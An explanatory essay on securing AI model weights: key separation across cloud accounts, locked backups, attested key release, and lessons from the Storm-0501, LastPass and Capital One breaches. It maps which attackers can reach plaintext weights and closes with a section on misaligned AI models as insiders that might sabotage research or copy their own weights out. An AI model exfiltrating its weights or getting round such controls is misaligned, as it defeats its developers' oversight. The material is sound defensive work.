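Microsoft (2025) describes how a criminal group called Storm-0501 took over a Global Administrator account, the most powerful identity in a large company's Azure tenant, which had no second login factor. The group made itself owner of all the company's Azure subscriptions, copied data out and began deleting storage accounts and backups. When locks and immutability policies (settings that forbid changes to stored files) blocked the deletions, it removed many of these protections first.

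Some policies blocked deletion, so the group encrypted the remaining files with a new key in a new vault and then deleted the key. The vault's soft delete feature made this reversible, and the news site The Record reported that the company recovered the key and, with it, the files. However, the group had already copied and deleted much of the company's other data. Keeping the keys in a separate subscription would not have helped much, because the group controlled every subscription in the tenant.

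### Copies that survive

The developer's best protection against all these losses is another copy of the weights that neither the storage administrators nor the key administrators can destroy. Versioning alone is not enough, because an attacker who administers the weights account can delete the old versions. S3 Object Lock can prevent this by blocking deletion of a version for a fixed period. Its compliance mode is the one to choose because nobody, including the account's root user, can lift the lock early, whereas governance mode lets someone with a special permission do so. The copy should also be in a separate backup account with its own administrators.

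S3 does not allow a file to be moved to another root key while the file is under a compliance lock, so a developer who locks the backup for a year must also keep its root key for that year. If a thief gains access to that key, the developer can disable it, but deleting it would mean losing the backup.

The backup needs a different root key from the original, under different control. Otherwise, deleting one key would make both copies unreadable. With client-side encryption, the developer only has to wrap the model's 32-byte data key twice, once with each root key, and store the wrapped copies in different places. With server-side encryption, the developer needs a second 2 TB copy of the weights, encrypted under the second root key.

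A second root key also gives thieves another target. If the developer has a 1 percent chance of losing each root key in a given year, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But if a thief has a 1 percent chance of gaining use of each key, their chance of getting at least one is almost 2 percent. The second key can be much harder to reach than the first, because no replica needs it. The developer could keep it in an HSM that stays disconnected except during recovery tests.

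Those tests should end with a working model. A team with no access to the original root key restores the files to an empty account, decrypts them with the second root key, compares their hashes with those recorded at release, and starts one replica. A test that only lists the backup files would miss a lost private key or a removed permission. The full test creates another readable copy of the weights, so the developer has to guard the test account as carefully as the serving account and delete the copy afterward.

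The developer can set different rules for disabling and deleting the root key. One person on duty should be able to disable it at any hour, because a mistake causes only some failed restarts and a colleague can re-enable the key. Deletion is never urgent, so it should require two people. On AWS, the developer can give the permission to schedule a deletion only to the automated role that makes reviewed changes to the key policy, and use a service control policy to deny it to every other identity in the key account. Someone who takes over a single key administrator's credentials could then take the model's replicas offline for a while but could not destroy the key.

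## What an attacker inside the weights account can reach

An attacker who administers the weights account can't read the weights on Amazon S3 if the root key is in a separate account and its key policy admits only the serving role. On Google Cloud and Azure, the same attacker can read them unless the developer encrypted the files before uploading them. Separate keys stop fewer of the attackers who start from a better position, such as those who have stolen serving credentials or work for the cloud provider.

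### Eight attackers and five designs

The table shows which attackers can get plaintext weights. Each attacker has only the access named in the left column, and the developer has made none of the policy mistakes described earlier. The external store's proxy runs outside AWS and accepts decryption requests only from `model-loader`, the serving role. In the last column, the root key is in the key account, and the key's policy also requires attestation.

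| What the attacker can do | Key in the same account | Separate account, S3 | Separate account, Google Cloud or Azure | External store, S3 | Client-side encryption, attested release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read files only | Often | No | Yes | No | No |
| Administer the weights account | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Use stolen credentials for the serving role | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Run code on a serving machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only inside the TEE |
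| Administer the key account | Yes (it is the same account) | No | No | No | No |
| Administer both accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Administer the whole organization | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the memory of the provider's machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by defeating the TEE or its verifier |

On Google Cloud or Azure, an attacker can reach the same things whether the keys are in an external store or a separate account. With client-side encryption, the attackers in the first two rows can copy ciphertext but can't decrypt it.

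### Reading files without permission on the key

On S3, an administrator of the weights account can create any number of roles with permission to read the files, but none of them can use the key under the key policy. On Google Cloud or Azure, permission on the files is enough, because the storage service uses the root key under its own identity. The same attacker therefore gets plaintext there even if the developer has copied the AWS arrangement exactly, with a separate project or subscription and a separate team for the keys.

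On those two clouds, an attacker without administrator access can take the model by using any identity allowed to read the files, including a backup program or an analyst's forgotten login. The developer should therefore assume that anyone with read permission can take the model.

On AWS, even a root key kept in the weights account gives some protection if the developer created the key and restricted its use, because someone with permission only to read files can't decrypt them. This would have hindered a group like Codefinger, whose stolen credentials let it read and write files. But an administrator can remove the restriction, and outsiders do obtain administrator credentials. RAND cites a search that found dozens of AWS administrator credentials in plaintext in packages on PyPI, a public library of Python software.

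### Stolen serving credentials and code on a serving machine

An attacker with the credentials of `model-loader` passes every check in the server-side designs, including the one at an external store's proxy. Keeping the key in another account or another building doesn't stop this attacker, because the developer has authorized `model-loader` to use the key in either case.

Attested release stops a thief who has only the credentials, because they also need a machine that started the approved software. A developer without attestation can let the role read files only from inside the serving account's network. This stops a thief who uses the credentials from outside that network, but not one working from a serving machine.

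An attacker running code on a serving machine is the hardest case for any key scheme, because the plaintext weights are already in memory and the machine's role can fetch the files again. A TEE protects only against code outside it, and it has other weaknesses, which an earlier section explained. The useful defenses limit what the machine can send out. Under RAND's Level 3, any code with access to the weights should also be small, depend on as little outside software as possible and offer only simple forms of access.

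### Key administrators and the organization above them

An administrator of the key account can change the key policy to let their own role use the key, but they still can't read the weights because the weights account hasn't given that role access to the files. With client-side encryption, they could unwrap the data keys, but they don't have the wrapped keys or the encrypted weights. Separating the accounts therefore protects against a rogue administrator of either one.

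An attacker who controls both the weights account and the key account can grant both permissions needed to decrypt the weights. An external key store is most useful against this attacker because its proxy still rejects the attacker's role, although a resource control policy could do the same more cheaply. Attestation alone doesn't help, because the attacker can remove the attestation requirement from the key policy.

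Someone who controls the whole organization can enter the serving account and act as `model-loader`, so even the external store's proxy accepts their requests. To stop them, the developer needs to combine attested release with a key server that the organization's administrators can't change. The people who approve software for the replicas must also be outside those administrators' control.

### Employees of the cloud provider

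With server-side encryption, a cloud provider employee who could inspect the storage service's memory could copy the plaintext weights, wherever the root key is stored. Attested key release instead keeps the plaintext inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the serving machine, but a developer who distrusts the provider also has to check the attestation somewhere the provider doesn't control.

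### Moving to an identity that may decrypt

If the KMS denies an attacker's request, the attacker will probably look for a way to reach `model-loader` from the weights account. They might find serving credentials in a script or configuration file, or target an employee who administers both accounts. The developer should keep credentials for other accounts out of the weights account, use separate login groups for the two accounts, and set an alert for any use of `model-loader` outside the serving machines.

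An attacker who can replace a weight file might be able to run code on a serving machine. Replicas load whatever the weights account supplies, and some older weight file formats can contain code that runs when a machine opens the file. Separate keys don't prevent this, because the attacker has to write a file, not read one.

Each replica should check a cryptographic signature before it opens a file, and the developer should store the weights in a format that holds only numbers and labels. The signing key must be kept outside the weights account. Client-side encryption with AES-GCM gives similar protection, because the attacker doesn't have the data key and so can't produce a file the replica will accept. The serving machines also shouldn't download their software or startup scripts from the weights account.

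### Weakening the encryption of the next model

An attacker who can't read the current model may try to make the next one readable. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during and after training. On S3, an administrator of the weights account can change the bucket's default encryption to keys that need no separate permission. Existing files keep their protection, but new checkpoints get the weaker default encryption if the uploader doesn't specify a key.

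If every upload names the root key, an attacker can't switch new files to a different key, including one of their own, by changing the bucket's default encryption settings. A policy in the training account should enforce this rule, because the attacker could delete it from the bucket policy. If the team encrypts the files before uploading them, their secrecy doesn't depend on the bucket's settings.

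The key administrators can also check uploads without relying on the weights account. If Bucket Keys are off, uploading 2,000 files should add 2,000 requests for new data keys to the key account's log. If no requests appear, S3 used some other key, and the attacker may already have the model. A safer approach is to upload one harmless file and wait for its log entry, which can take about 20 minutes, before sending the weights.

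### Finding a less protected copy

The attacker may not need the encrypted files. RAND warns that even if a system is otherwise well protected, thieves can steal the weights if less secure copies exist. A training cluster may keep its own checkpoints, a safety team may have a copy for tests, and an engineer may have left one on a disk after fixing a fault.

Some of these copies have been on very exposed machines. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, SL5 Task Force co-lead Thiergart (2025) said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Her remark is more than a year old, and she expected the practice to decline. RAND's examples of misconfigured systems include a 2023 incident when Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.

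Compressed copies are easier to steal. At 4 bits per weight, the 2 TB model in the example shrinks to 500 GB, which fits on a laptop's drive. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy it in under seven minutes.

The key account's log can help find copies made by decrypting the stored files, but not copies taken from the training cluster before encryption. RAND's Level 2 therefore requires developers to keep weights only on servers, and either to prevent unapproved copies or to search the company's network for them regularly. Level 3 allows only a small number of centrally managed storage locations. No more than 20 people may make copies, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

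Researchers will be tempted to make private copies if the official route is too restrictive. RAND suggests letting them run any code they like next to the weights, in an environment that limits what they can take out. One version limits each researcher to 1 GB of output a month and allows at most 50 accounts. A single researcher would need almost 42 years to take out the 500 GB copy, and all 50 together would need ten months.

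That may overstate the protection, because many large models use only some of their parts for each word, and RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the compressed copy is 125 GB, which attackers using 50 accounts together could extract in two and a half months. RAND therefore recommends setting the limits as if the model were at most a tenth of its actual size.

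### LastPass and the four engineers

A 2022 breach at LastPass, a password manager company, shows how a thief may respond to finding that the keys are stored elsewhere. An intruder took over a software engineer's work laptop and used it to enter the company's cloud development environment. LastPass's chief executive, Toubba (2023), wrote in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* that the intruder copied 14 of 200 software repositories, along with technical documents and some internal credentials.

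Some of the credentials were encrypted, and the intruder didn't have the keys. According to My TechDecisions, which relayed LastPass's account, those keys were available only in a secured system that coordinated backups and in a restricted set of shared folders that LastPass's infrastructure engineers kept in a LastPass vault.

LastPass thought the keys were safe because only four senior employees had them in their vaults, according to ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach*. The next day, the intruder targeted one of the four, an engineer. Dark Reading reports that the intruder broke into the engineer's home computer through a flaw in a media player and installed a keylogger. RAND notes that a fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

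The intruder captured the engineer's master password and used a cookie from a trusted device to get past the second login check. The engineer's business vault contained an AWS access key and the decryption key, ITPro reports. According to a decision by Alberta's privacy commissioner (OIPC), the exported vault held access and decryption keys for production backups in S3, for other cloud storage and for some database backups.

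Because the keys were kept separately, the intruder couldn't use the encrypted credentials and had to mount another attack. But the separation also left only a few people to target, and Toubba says the information stolen in the first attack helped the intruder choose targets. With one engineer's password, the intruder got into a vault that gave them permission to fetch both the backups and the keys to decrypt them.

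Limiting access to four people still leaves a sizable risk. If each has a 2 percent chance of losing their credentials in a year, and the losses are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 8 percent. If decryption required two of the four people, a thief would need two sets of credentials, and the chance that at least two people lose theirs in a year is about 1 in 430. In its press release on the LastPass case, the ICO (2025), Britain's data protection regulator, advised companies to restrict risky access to specific groups of users. That advice is sound but not enough, because LastPass had already restricted access to the keys in this way.

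The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) put more weight on how those employees logged in. LastPass let them open business vaults from personal devices and link their personal and business accounts under one master password. The regulator fined LastPass's British subsidiary £1,228,283. LastPass finished giving all its employees company mobile devices at the end of 2024.

An AI developer can avoid the worst damage from an attacker inside the weights account by keeping the root key in a KMS or HSM, where no engineer can export it. The developer should also give machines the right to decrypt, and prevent engineers from acting as `model-loader` from a laptop.

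The intruder also stole backups of customers' password vaults. LastPass could not decrypt the sensitive contents, because each customer's device had encrypted them with a key made from a master password that LastPass never had. According to the ICO's *LastPass UK Ltd* (2025), the most sensitive data stayed encrypted even after the theft. But LastPass itself had encrypted a separate database of login data with a key stored elsewhere, and Toubba says that key was among the stolen secrets.

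This is good evidence for client-side encryption, but it applies only partly to model weights, because an AI developer's own machines have to decrypt the weights, whereas LastPass never needed to read its customers' vaults. Model weights are safer in one respect, because nobody can guess a random 256-bit data key. A thief can try to guess a LastPass customer's master password on their own computer, though LastPass slowed each guess with 100,100 rounds of hashing by default.

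### Capital One and the access that also decrypted

In 2019, an intruder took data about people who had held or applied for credit cards at Capital One, a US bank. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that prosecutors charged Paige Thompson, a former AWS employee, with exploiting an improperly configured firewall to reach the data between March and July. The attack came from outside and exploited the bank's own settings, so it provides little evidence about the danger from a provider's current staff.

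Capital One said that it encrypted its data as standard practice, but that in this case "the unauthorized access also enabled the decrypting of data". The intruder most likely acted under an identity that, like the stolen serving role in the table, could both read the files and use the key. Moving the root key to another account would not have helped if that identity had kept its permission to decrypt.

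A separate key team might still have prevented the breach by asking why an identity reachable through a firewall needed to decrypt customer data. AI developers can ask the same about every role in their key policy. A program that only monitors replicas or balances traffic between them does not need to decrypt weights, even if it runs in the serving account.

Capital One also tokenized some fields, replacing the real values with stand-ins, so a thief who decrypts a file finds only the stand-ins in those fields. Developers can't tokenize model weights, because a replica needs the real numbers to produce an answer.

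The intrusion also went unnoticed for months, until an outside security researcher reported the flaw on 17 July. The bank expected the incident to cost $100 million to $150 million. To catch an intruder with a permitted identity, someone has to compare the decryption log with what the replicas should be doing, for instance by checking that each burst of 2,000 key requests matches a replica that actually started.

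Storm-0501's 2025 attack on a company's Azure subscriptions is a more recent example of the same weakness, because the identity the group took over had authority over all the subscriptions.

### RAND's test of two independent layers

RAND's Level 3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, requires two independent security layers. Each must hold even if an attacker has completely defeated the other. RAND wants each layer tested separately. If either fails, the developer has to treat the whole system as having failed, even if the other layer protected the weights. Level 4 requires four such layers and Level 5 eight.

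A developer can apply this test to separate accounts by giving the testers full control of the weights account and checking whether they can get plaintext. They should fail on S3 but succeed on Google Cloud or Azure with server-side encryption, where the key's permissions give no extra protection against this attacker. The developer should then give the testers control of the key account instead. On S3, they should fail again, because they can't read the files.

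Next, the testers should get the credentials of `model-loader`. These credentials open both accounts, so the two layers are independent only against people who lack the serving role. Attestation adds a layer that still works if the role is stolen, and a limit on outgoing data adds one that still works if malicious code runs on a serving machine. On their own, an S3 bucket and a separate key account don't meet Level 3 against either kind of attacker.

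Two layers can also fail together if they share a system. If one login directory, deployment tool or management account can change both policies, the testers should start there. Thiergart and colleagues apply a similar idea to network links in their SL5 draft. It requires two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

The developer can run these tests without risking the real model by filling 2,000 files with random numbers and protecting them the same way as the real weights. If testers recover the numbers, they have found a weakness, and the key team can see whether its alerts worked. RAND recommends using an expert outside team with access to the system's design and code, and with employee credentials so that it can imitate an insider.

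Many AI developers may not have reached this standard. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing Level 2 and moving toward Level 3, and that some were much further behind.

### Dedicated devices for keys

Level 3 also requires dedicated devices for weights and for anything critical to their security, such as encryption keys. These devices must not run less secure software or serve other organizations. The shared HSMs behind AWS KMS don't meet this requirement, but a CloudHSM cluster or an HSM in the developer's own building can. It is less clear whether Google's single-tenant service and Azure Managed HSM do, because they isolate customers by partition.

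Dedicated hardware security modules (HSMs) protect against a flaw that lets one customer reach another customer's keys. They do little against the attacker in the example, because the key policy already blocks that attacker on S3. A developer with limited time should therefore correct the permissions before buying HSMs.

The rule is more useful if the developer also applies it to the computers people use to manage keys. At LastPass, the engineer could open the vault containing the decryption keys on a home computer that also ran an outdated media player. Key administrators should have separate work computers with only the software they need, and the key policy or login system should reject requests from any other computer.

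### People with emergency access to every key

Companies often give a few people "break glass" access, which bypasses the normal controls in an emergency. RAND is particularly worried about this access. Its interviewees said that even in systems with several layers of defense, someone in operations, legal or a team that handles police requests might have access to all the relevant encryption keys. Some of these people have little technical training, which makes them easier to trick.

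In the example, such a person would make the separation between the accounts almost worthless. Even if the key policy named only `model-loader`, an emergency role could still change the policy and read the files. The developer should list everyone who can reach both accounts by any route, including account recovery and the management account. Experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or impractical.

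An emergency role rarely needs to decrypt anything itself. If a mistaken policy change has locked out the replicas, two people can restore `model-loader`'s permission with a prepared change. A lawyer who needs records for a court can get the logs without the weights. Emergency access should expire within hours and alert people who don't have it.

RAND's Level 4 requires at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to software that can access weights, so that an intruder can't approve their own change overnight. The same delay would suit routine changes to the key policy, but it would be too long in an emergency, so the developer has to decide in advance which few changes can skip it.

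Level 5 also forbids any alternative way to recover the keys. Attackers can then no longer target people with emergency access, but a developer that loses a key could lose the model. A developer that depends on one model for its income will probably find this too risky unless it can keep another protected copy under a key with equally strict rules.

### AI models as insiders

The insider may also be an AI model. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models (those pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) and compromised models as a distinct kind of insider threat. They worry that such a model might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company. Their draft says defenses against hostile states would also help against these models, but it doesn't yet include any defenses specific to misaligned ones.

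A model's place in the table depends on its access. A model that only answers users' questions has no cloud credentials and would first have to find a flaw in the software that runs it. A model that writes and deploys the developer's software may already have an administrator's permissions, and separate accounts stop it only if it lacks access to at least one of them. The developer should therefore not give such a model any role that can decrypt weights or change a key policy, or count an AI reviewer as one of the two people who must approve a change.

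If a model gains control of the machine it runs on, its weights are already there in plaintext, so the KMS can no longer protect them. The draft's physical limit on outgoing data would still slow the copying. In her talk, Thiergart said that no system could contain a superintelligent model indefinitely, but strong containment could give people time to find better solutions.
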